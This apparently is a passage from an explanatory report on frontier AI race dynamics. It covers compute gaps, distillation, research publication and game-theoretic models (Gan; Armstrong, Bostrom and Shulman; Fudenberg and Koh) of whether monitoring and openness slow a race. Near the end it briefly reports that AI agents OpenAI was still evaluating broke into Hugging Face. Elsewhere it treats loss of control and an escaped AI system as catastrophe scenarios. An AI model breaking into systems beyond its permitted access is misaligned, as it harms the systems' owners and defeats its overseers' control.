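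A tenfold gap in compute spending is realistic for some companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. It then examines whether developers with a tenth of the compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models.

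Copying already works fairly well without compulsory publication. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Publication would speed up copying, since followers would no longer spend months working out what the leader did.

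Followers would still have to train their own models. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release might need three months for the training run, while the leader kept advancing. If capability doubled every month, those three months would leave an eightfold gap. Under Plan A, a follower with enough chips could watch the leader's training run and start its own before the leader had finished.

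Publication also helps the leaders, who can read their followers' work and often have more compute to use it with. The transformer saves proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so sharing it helped the biggest developers most. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect something similar from techniques for training models on scattered computers. These techniques let small groups pool their chips, but the largest companies can adopt them too.

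Published research might favour followers by saving them compute on experiments. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more for them than for their final training runs. If a follower used three-quarters of its compute for experiments and the rest for its final training run, and the leader's published results made all of those experiments unnecessary, it could make the final run four times as large. The leader would still have to run experiments to find the next advance. A follower would actually save less than this, since it would need some experiments of its own to make the leader's methods work on its data and chips.

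Followers already help each other keep up, to some extent, by publishing openly. In *Two Loops*, written for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) concludes that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite significant shortages of compute, partly because most of them publish their code and weights. By March 2026, developers outside Alibaba had built more than 100,000 variants of its Qwen models.

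### What they could learn from the leader's models

Followers can also train on text that a stronger model has written, a method usually called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for a developer with little compute to keep up, and guesses it can make each chip several times as productive, though probably not ten times. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude.

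A distilled model loses more ability the smaller it is. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on a difficult science test. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work. Developers can distill only the models they have access to, so a leader can protect itself by keeping its best model private.

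Plan A would remove much of that protection, because the public would keep access to the best models. The limit of 1 megabyte a second on data leaving a research campus would hardly slow distillation. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, that much data could leave in four and a half hours, and the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would take less than five days.

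The leader would keep some advantages even then. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models continuously on feedback from users. A company with more customers would have more feedback. Plan A would keep customers' conversations private, so a follower with the published training method would still lack the leader's feedback.

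Skilled staff are also hard to share. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for local prices, the American companies pay about twice as much. Public research would give researchers elsewhere more to learn from, but a company that can afford the best people would probably still use a published method sooner and with fewer mistakes.

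### How much the chips would matter

Publishing algorithms would nearly end the leaders' advantage if most progress came from them, but would change little if most came from compute. Researchers haven't agreed on how much each contributes. The same Epoch AI article estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, though the o1 figure is a very rough guess. This suggests that good methods can sometimes make up for having a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek followed OpenAI and knew that the approach worked. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of each chip. The research that Krier cites against Plan A suggests instead that compute matters more.

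Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because developers need compute to discover algorithms. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

Automated research could make chips even more important, since a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers. If all research were fully transparent, its rivals would soon learn most of what those AI researchers found, so the company would gain much less from running more of them.

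Publishing model weights wouldn't remove the need for chips either. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for running the model has at least 64 AI chips, so most people who download the weights can't run the model.

Publishing research on its own would therefore still leave developers ranked largely by their compute. The United States would probably stay ahead of China, and a country with few chips could understand the best models but not build one. Plan A needs both open research and its ceiling on capability for followers to catch up with the leaders.

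A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could catch up by using the same published methods if the ceiling stayed in place for roughly two years after the leader reached it. Forethought estimates that compute would grow about a hundredfold under the deal by 2033. If that took four years and each developer's compute grew at the same rate, the follower would need two years to have as many chips as the leader has today. If distillation reduced the disadvantage from tenfold to about threefold, one year might be enough.

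## Whether more developers means a faster race

If followers caught up with the leaders, more developers would compete at the frontier, and each might hurry more because of the others. Open research could slow them by making discoveries less worth racing for. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models both effects together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, adding developers makes each of them race harder, but developers who published everything immediately would slow almost to a halt.

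### A race between three developers

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among making its AI more capable (the "research share"), safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, three identical developers each have a research share of 50%, use another 5% for safety research, and finish the takeoff period in 18 months.

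A developer that cuts its research share finishes later, but not by as much as one might expect, because its compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Gan also assumes that a developer needs four times as much compute to do research twice as fast. With these numbers, a developer with a research share of x% takes T months, where

2<sup>T/12</sup> = 1 + √(50/x) × (2<sup>18/12</sup> − 1)

In the equation, 12 is the number of months research capacity takes to double, and 18 is the length of the takeoff period in months at a 50% share. If a developer halves its share to 25%, the square root is about 1.41 and the right-hand side is about 3.59. Since 2 to the power of 1.84 is about 3.59, T is 12 × 1.84, or about 22.1 months. Halving the research share lengthens the takeoff period by only about four months.

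The hazard is the chance per month that AI causes a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, given that it hasn't done so already. Part of it comes from using powerful models, and part from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. The three developers share this hazard, because a catastrophe that starts with one destroys the value of all three.

A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. Developers who slow down therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. At full speed, the chance of a catastrophe during the takeoff period is 75%. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when capability is highest and rising fastest.

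### What makes each developer hurry

Gan compares the race with a common rule, a single research share that binds all developers and maximizes their combined payoff. That payoff excludes what customers gain and what the public would lose in a catastrophe, so the rule serves the industry's interests but not necessarily society's.

Waiting costs the industry little because the developers discount future profits at 3% a year, or 0.25% a month. If they acted together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than 0.25% in relative terms.

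A developer acting alone has two more reasons to hurry. If it delays, it bears the whole loss from its delay but removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would, and its rivals benefit as much as it does. It would also fall behind in a contest for a commercial prize. A year's head start over two evenly matched rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning from a third to 55%. When all three are level, falling a month behind reduces a developer's expected payoff by about 2.5%, ten times the loss from waiting itself.

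The developer loses 2.75% a month from waiting and falling behind combined. Delaying alone brings only a third of the safety of a joint delay, so the developer will slow down only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by three times that loss, or about 8.3%. At full speed, this means an increase from 25% to about 27%. The industry as a whole would accept the delay for about one thirty-third of that improvement.

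The table shows the results when Gan removes one or both forces. The 37-month figure comes from putting a 3.1% research share into the formula above.

| Forces at work | Improvement in survival needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both (the race)** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Prize contest only** | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
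| **Shared hazard only** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Neither (common rule)** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the prize depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If developers first start to count all the harm their research could do, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the harm behaves as if every reason to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong.

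The average of the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the prize would matter slightly less than the shared hazard.

These effects don't require a winner-take-all contest. By the same odds, a three-month lead over two level rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning only from 33% to about 39%. But the outcome depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. If it were worth half as much, developers would use 8% of their compute for research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. If it were worth twice as much, they would use 95% and leave nothing for customers. Better evidence on how easily customers switch to a later model could therefore change the result greatly.

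Research would continue even at a 0.06% share of compute, because compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share would be more compute than the developer owned in total at the start. By Gan's equations, developers would spend about 64 of the 69 months in the lower half of the capability scale and less than five in the upper half, compared with about three in the upper half when they race. Nearly all the extra safety would therefore have to come from studying relatively weak models.

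*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) criticises fixed limits on research compute for this reason. It argues that time is worth more late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with alignment. It favours limiting the risk that each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, but acknowledges that these estimates would be easier to get wrong or abuse than a count of chips.

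In the model, if the common rule could postpone the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the risk would still fall from 75% to 47%.

### More developers, each racing harder

Gan proves that a developer with more competitors demands a bigger improvement in safety before it will slow down, because it is responsible for a smaller part of the shared hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from.

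| Developers | Improvement in survival needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **3** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **4** | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth developer doesn't speed up the race, because the other four have already taken all their compute away from customers and can't go any faster. Going from three developers to two affects its speed far more, which helps the case for merging projects.

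These figures assume that an extra developer adds no danger of its own. The industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same and is divided among the developers, so the risk rises only because they race harder. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, in which each developer brings its own hazard, much like another draw from the urn of possible AI systems. Under that assumption, a fourth developer makes the others slightly less eager to race, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The total risk still rises with each added developer in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five, so more developers can make the race both slower and more dangerous.

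In the model, newcomers are as advanced as everyone else and have as much compute. A real company with a tenth of the leaders' chips would be much less likely to win, so it would give the leaders less reason to hurry. This makes today's followers somewhat less worrying, but the reassurance mostly doesn't apply to Plan A, under which the followers are supposed to catch up.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Gan's model gives each new developer its own compute, but this one keeps total resources fixed, so the finding that competition pushes companies towards speed doesn't depend on newcomers bringing more chips.

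They also identify a critical number of companies. Companies expect to gain from building AGI when there are fewer than this, but when there are more, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda gives the reason in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work. A company that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

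Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer if there are few companies, because each can then also do more safety work. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the ones that remain. Plan A would do roughly the reverse, helping more companies reach the frontier and limiting what all of them may build.

The kind of developer matters as well as the number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. The partnership of middle powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose might not have this effect, since it would start far behind and have to hurry to catch up.

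### Developers who publish everything

In Gan's version of open source, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, and all of them build on the same research. If one does more research, all three advance equally, so it gains no advantage in the contest for the prize.

Sharing everything also stops the shared hazard from distorting a developer's choice. A developer working separately gets the full benefit of finishing earlier when it speeds up, but counts only its own share of the extra danger. When developers share everything, its extra research brings the finish forward by only a third as much, which matches its third of the extra danger. It then weighs safety against delay as the whole industry would, and chooses the same slow pace as under the common rule without being forced to.

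This is why Gan finds both that more developers race harder and that open developers don't race. Each extra competitor strengthens the two forces that make developers hurry, but complete publication removes both forces. The equation for the pace under complete publication doesn't include the number of developers, so thirty would go no faster than three. If the assumptions held, Plan A could have many developers without speeding up the race.

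The AI Futures Project uses the same logic in a proposal for the United States alone. It suggests that companies might have to spend 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. A company would then have little reason to secretly use this compute to make its models more capable. Auditors could mainly check that the work was public, instead of deciding whether each experiment was really about safety.

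Gan's model leaves out one way that publication could speed up AI development. It averages the developers' research, so three developers who share their findings advance no faster than one working alone. In practice, they could avoid repeating each other's experiments. If sharing tripled the useful research and each developer kept its research share at 50%, Gan's formula would give a takeoff period of 12.5 months instead of 18. In the model, however, the developers would respond by doing less research. Real companies may have other reasons to keep up their research, such as winning customers from older products or pleasing a government that wants to beat a rival country. If those reasons are strong enough, publication would mostly help everyone go faster.

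### Where real publication falls short

A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. The length of the delay limits the size of that head start, but closely matched companies compete over small leads, so even a short delay could preserve much of the incentive to hurry. Gan notes that part of the race would return but doesn't calculate how much.

Developers may also keep some work private. Plan A expects about a third of algorithmic progress not to spread, so companies could still race for that share even under the plan.

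The model also assumes that developers who share their findings all finish at the same time, but a developer with more chips could finish sooner. That developer would have a reason to buy even more chips unless governments also limited compute, as Plan A proposes.

Foreign rivals can read published research too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign follower that starts six months behind the leader. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Both time figures are based on AI Futures Project estimates, and the 81% was set to fit them rather than measured. Publishing more would presumably help the follower catch up sooner.

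The common rule makes the takeoff period 51 months longer, so a foreign follower that kept racing would overtake the leader long before the period ended. Some rules that make a country's own developers safer can raise the risk for the world. In Gan's calculations, a monthly limit on risk and a requirement to use only older models for AI research both have this effect. They slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when a follower that keeps racing can catch up and have very capable AI too.

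For similar reasons, the AI Futures Project finds total research transparency less attractive if the United States adopts it alone than as part of an international deal, though it says this depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point to another possible side effect. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. They are more likely to release too early when being first brings a bigger advantage and when their systems are more alike. If one system turns out to be safe, a similar one probably is too, and when both companies are selling, the one that released first has the larger market share.

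Published methods would reduce the advantage of being first but make AI systems more alike. The model doesn't cover publication, so it can't show which effect would be stronger. In this model, competition can also make companies too slow, since each may wait to learn from what happens when the other goes first. The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after a trial period, which is more realistic for a faulty product than for an AI system that has escaped.

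### One company's restraint and the White House Accord

Without a common rule or open research, a cautious company could still slow down by itself, but in Gan's model this reduces the risk much less than a common limit would. If one of three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

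Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its competitors also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each developer would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small. The model's baseline is exactly at the boundary between these cases, so competitors don't respond. Whether restraint spreads therefore depends on how much of the profit from AI goes to the winner.

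In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This voluntary agreement covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still has as much to gain from going faster.

The accord could make the race safer if audits led companies to do more safety work, but the companies would offset part of the improvement by speeding up. If every developer raised its safety work from 5% to 25% of compute, each would also raise its research share from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited research. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66% after developers sped up.

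A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large benefit. Gan's conclusion is about speed, and the model can't show whether the audits would work or how much extra safety research they would produce.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". The project also estimated that good regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%. Gan uses that estimate to set how quickly safety research works, by assuming that a 12-month pause would bring the same reduction. The project also wrote Plan A, so the model's figures can't count as independent support for the plan. The model assumes that extra time would make AI much safer, so its results aren't evidence for that claim. In the model, if safety research taught developers nothing, they wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were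 racing or following a common rule.

The 50% research share is also an input. Gan sets the strength of the prize contest so that developers choose this share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't show that AI companies face one that strong.

The fit fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers choose 50%. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces exposure more. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period run from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this short isn't an extreme case. If the strength of the contest stays at its baseline value, the result still has the same direction. With a 12-month takeoff period, developers then raise their research share to 95%, finish in 9.4 months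 and face a 79% risk.

The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's figure, but they are low enough that the full-speed risk could be below 12%. At a 10% risk, impatience and the shared hazard would push developers past a 50% research share even without a prize. Publishing everything would still remove the shared hazard's effect, but developers who saw little danger would have less reason to go slowly.

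The model also leaves out income from customers, which is why four developers can stop serving them altogether. Real companies need that income to pay for chips. Including this income could slow the race, because using chips for research would mean giving up sales, or speed it up, because better models earn more.

Finally, each developer chooses a research share at the start and keeps it, so it can't respond when a rival pulls ahead or slows down. In an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers likewise decide only once how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (both Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) study companies that can watch each other and change course.

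## Whether seeing rivals' progress slows a race

"Transparency" can mean sharing research with rivals or letting them see how much progress a developer has made, and the two can affect a race differently. A developer that publishes a training method gives up an advantage, which is why developers who publish everything immediately hardly race at all in Gan's model. A developer could instead keep its methods secret but let outsiders see how capable its unreleased models are and whether it is training a stronger one. Its rivals would then know how far ahead or behind they were, but would be no better at building AI.

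Plan A would do both. A government could also require only the monitoring, which would burden the leading companies much less. Whether monitoring slows a race depends on what developers see and what they can still do about it.

### Learning how strong the rivals are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

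Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster to a team with an enmity of 1, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins. The teams choose their safety levels at the same time and can't change them afterwards.

Suppose enmity is 1 and μ is 2. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

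| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team's capability, including its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team's capability** | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55%, but a tenth of those wins would be disasters. Its chance of building a working AI therefore falls from 50% to about 49%, so it is better off staying safe.

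Now suppose both teams learn that their capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. If both stay completely safe, the weaker team is certain to lose. By lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, it could win and still have almost an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. The stronger team would then have to lower its safety level to get back in front, and the weaker team would respond. This continues until the stronger team's safety level falls to 0.2, because the weaker team can't beat that even with no precautions. The stronger team then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

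If the two capabilities had been at least 1 apart, the stronger team could have stayed completely safe and still won. Full information is therefore most dangerous when teams are closely matched. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.5 would choose a safety level of only 0.25.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information about rivals has two opposing effects on risk in similar races between states. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close have more reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harm from close matches always outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, so complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives.

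Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI projects were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. But today's developers can test one another's public models as soon as they come out, so keeping them ignorant isn't really possible. The more realistic choice is whether each developer knows only about its own unreleased work or about everyone's. In the model, which of these is safer depends on enmity. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everyone's.

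Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to build trust and reduce enmity. In their model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk. Someone could therefore accept their warning about revealing capabilities and still support publishing research. They add that keeping capabilities secret can itself damage the trust needed for an agreement.

### Stopping when a rival might not

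In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh use a model of two firms to explain why companies that would both like to stop might not do so.

Each firm's technology improves at a constant speed until the firm stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The risk at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

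Good monitoring limits a race between two firms if each sees immediately when the other stops and both know that the other is rational. Eventually the danger outweighs what either firm could gain by continuing alone. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes any further. Competition may still push them further than a single firm would go. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of development, but two competing firms could go as far as 3.5.

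Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for too long before its rival followed.

The paper's main numerical example has no units, but it is easier to follow if one unit of time is a year. The hazard is then 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year. With these numbers, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if news that one firm has stopped takes at least 15 years on average to reach the other. Slow news would therefore do little to prevent a stop if the danger is this extreme and both firms are sure that the other is rational.

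This changes if each firm thinks the other may never stop, whatever happens. The table shows the value of each choice, in years of the firm's current profit, when news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive.

| What the firm does | If the rival is willing to stop | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops on a date when it expects the rival to stop too** | 10 | 0.74 |
| **Continues past that date until it sees that the rival has stopped** | 5.45 | 1.18 |
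| **Stops first and waits for the rival to follow** | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| **Races forever, as its rival does** | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Waiting for proof costs the firm about 4.5 years of profit if the rival is willing to stop, and saves it about 0.4 years if the rival isn't. Stopping on the expected date is better than waiting if the firm puts the chance that its rival is willing above about 9%. Stopping first, with no shared date to rely on, is better than racing forever if that chance is above about 17%.

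These two thresholds separate three levels of trust. With low trust, here below 9%, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, willing firms stop at once in one equilibrium, and nobody ever stops in another. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile, so two willing firms are less likely to race forever. The probability that they do is at most 25% if the odds that a rival is willing are twice the odds at the threshold, and it keeps falling as trust grows.

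The thresholds are this low only because racing is so dangerous in the example. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, or a 45% chance of disaster within a year, disaster would be certain unless each firm thought there was more than about a 38% chance that its rival was willing.

### How faster news can make things worse

Faster news of a rival's progress makes it safer for a firm to stop first, because the rival follows sooner. But the firm also loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show how these two effects work against each other when each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop.

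If news takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can stop together. Waiting for proof would expose them to disaster for years, so a willing firm would rather risk stopping on the expected date. If news takes between about 7 and 28 months, waiting adds little enough risk that each firm prefers to wait for the other, and neither ever stops. If the average is below about 7 months, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a willing rival would soon follow.

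In this example, cutting the average delay from 30 months to 12 would turn a race that might stop into one that never does. Cutting it further to 3 months would make stopping possible again, but not certain. In the model, the probability that two willing firms would race forever is at most about 56%.

An 8% chance also means the firms trust each other very little. If their beliefs were accurate, both would be willing to stop less than 1% of the time, so better monitoring could hardly change the outcome. The example matters more for firms that are willing to stop but badly underestimate each other's willingness. Public statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei might help such firms if their rivals believed them.

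In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes from the model that a slowdown would need both information from companies about their AI development and tools for checking it, as in nuclear arms control. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. In the model, monitoring shows only whether a firm has stopped, not whether it would be willing to. If governments could physically verify and enforce a stop, a firm would rely less on guesses about its rival's intentions.

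### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few companies would stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it whenever they like. Safety research advances at a constant pace, slower than the firms' full speed. There is a hazard only while the best AI exceeds the level that safety research can handle. The hazard may increase as the gap widens, and it continues even if the firms pause.

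The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race at full speed. In the other, which the paper calls pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. Under pacing, firms that are level and at the safe limit advance together at the pace of safety research.

If the effects on profit are the same as before and safety research advances at half of the firms' full speed, each firm's profits grow at 25% a year when both race and 12.5% when both pace. If the hazard is also the same however far the firms go beyond the safe limit, pacing is better for both when racing would bring a hazard of more than 12.5% a year.

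A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up 25 percentage points of growth from its own progress if it slows to the pace of safety research, so it would slow down only if the hazard was above 25% a year.

| Hazard beyond the safe limit | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below 12.5% a year** | Racing, but no lasting pacing |
| **12.5% to 25% a year** | Either racing or pacing |
| **Above 25% a year** | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

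In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. Unlike a government limit, this arrangement is enforced by the firms themselves, and it depends on each noticing what the other does.

Faster safety research helps by lowering the two thresholds in the example. If the research advanced at 80% of the firms' full speed, the thresholds would fall to 5% and 10% a year, because firms would give up less growth by matching its pace.

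If AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would reduce its growth and still leave it exposed to disaster. Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe, since under some conditions they could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying within the safe limit.

### Models that stay hidden until release

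The threat to race works only if a firm finds out quickly that its rival has started racing. Since developers keep their newest models private for a while, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which nobody outside a firm can see a new model until the firm deploys it. A firm could race in secret until then and keep its whole lead, even if its rival raced at full speed as soon as it found out.

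The longest delay that still allows pacing depends strongly on the hazard. The figures below come from applying the paper's formula to the same example, assuming firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

| Hazard beyond the safe limit | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| **13% a year** | About 3 months |
| **15% a year** | About 14 months |
| **20% a year** | About 4.5 years |

If companies put the danger above 25% a year, pacing is possible however long it takes them to see rivals' progress. Below 12.5%, it is impossible even with a very short delay. Visibility therefore matters most when companies think the danger only slightly outweighs the growth they would give up. Companies that see little danger would race even if they could watch each other perfectly.

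The paper suggests that evaluators working inside the companies could track unreleased AI systems and shorten the delay. The case for this may be stronger than the paper's model implies. The model assumes that an AI system neither benefits its developer nor poses any danger until it is deployed, but developers use unreleased systems for research. Accidents can also happen before release, as when agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face.

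### Why the models give different answers

A disaster harms every developer in all three models, but the models differ in what developers can see and whether they can respond.

| Model | What developers can see | How they can respond | Effect of seeing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | How capable each rival is | They can't, because they choose only once | Usually more danger |
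| **Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*** | Whether the rival has stopped | By stopping for good | Less danger if trust is complete, but sometimes more if it isn't |
| ***Cooperating against Catastrophe*** | How far the rival has got | By changing speed at any time | Pacing is easier to sustain |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn a fixed fact about their rivals. A team that finds a close competitor can't offer to slow down if the other does, so it can only use the information to decide how many precautions to drop. In the newer models, a firm sees what its rival is doing and can respond to restraint by showing restraint itself.

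This difference matters for Plan A because its developers would be equally advanced and able to see one another's work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is the most dangerous position, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms in that position can advance safely together. Under Plan A, governments would also enforce a ceiling, so the developers wouldn't have to rely on threats.

Which model fits better depends on how long the race lasts compared with the time developers need to notice a change and respond. Over several years, they could adjust to each other many times. If an intelligence explosion took a few weeks and news of it took months to reach rivals, each developer would in effect choose only once. Monitoring that helped during a gradual race could then make the final stage more dangerous, because closely matched developers would see that a small cut in precautions might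 decide who wins.

### More than two developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which cover any number of teams, adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh's results on slow news, trust and pacing cover only two firms. They extend the limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* to any number of firms, but only if every firm immediately sees when another stops and no firm doubts that the others are rational. The two-firm results may not hold for the dozens of companies that Plan A hopes to bring to the frontier.

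Trust may be the hardest part to extend to many firms, since a single firm that refuses to stop leaves everyone in danger. If each rival independently had a 90% chance of being willing to stop, a firm with one rival could be fairly confident, but with nine rivals the chance that all were willing would be only 39%.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. If the danger also depended on how many firms were near the frontier, each firm that stopped would make it safer for the others to continue. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could encourage the remaining firms to race for longer. Models with only two firms would barely show this effect.

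### A race game for people and language models

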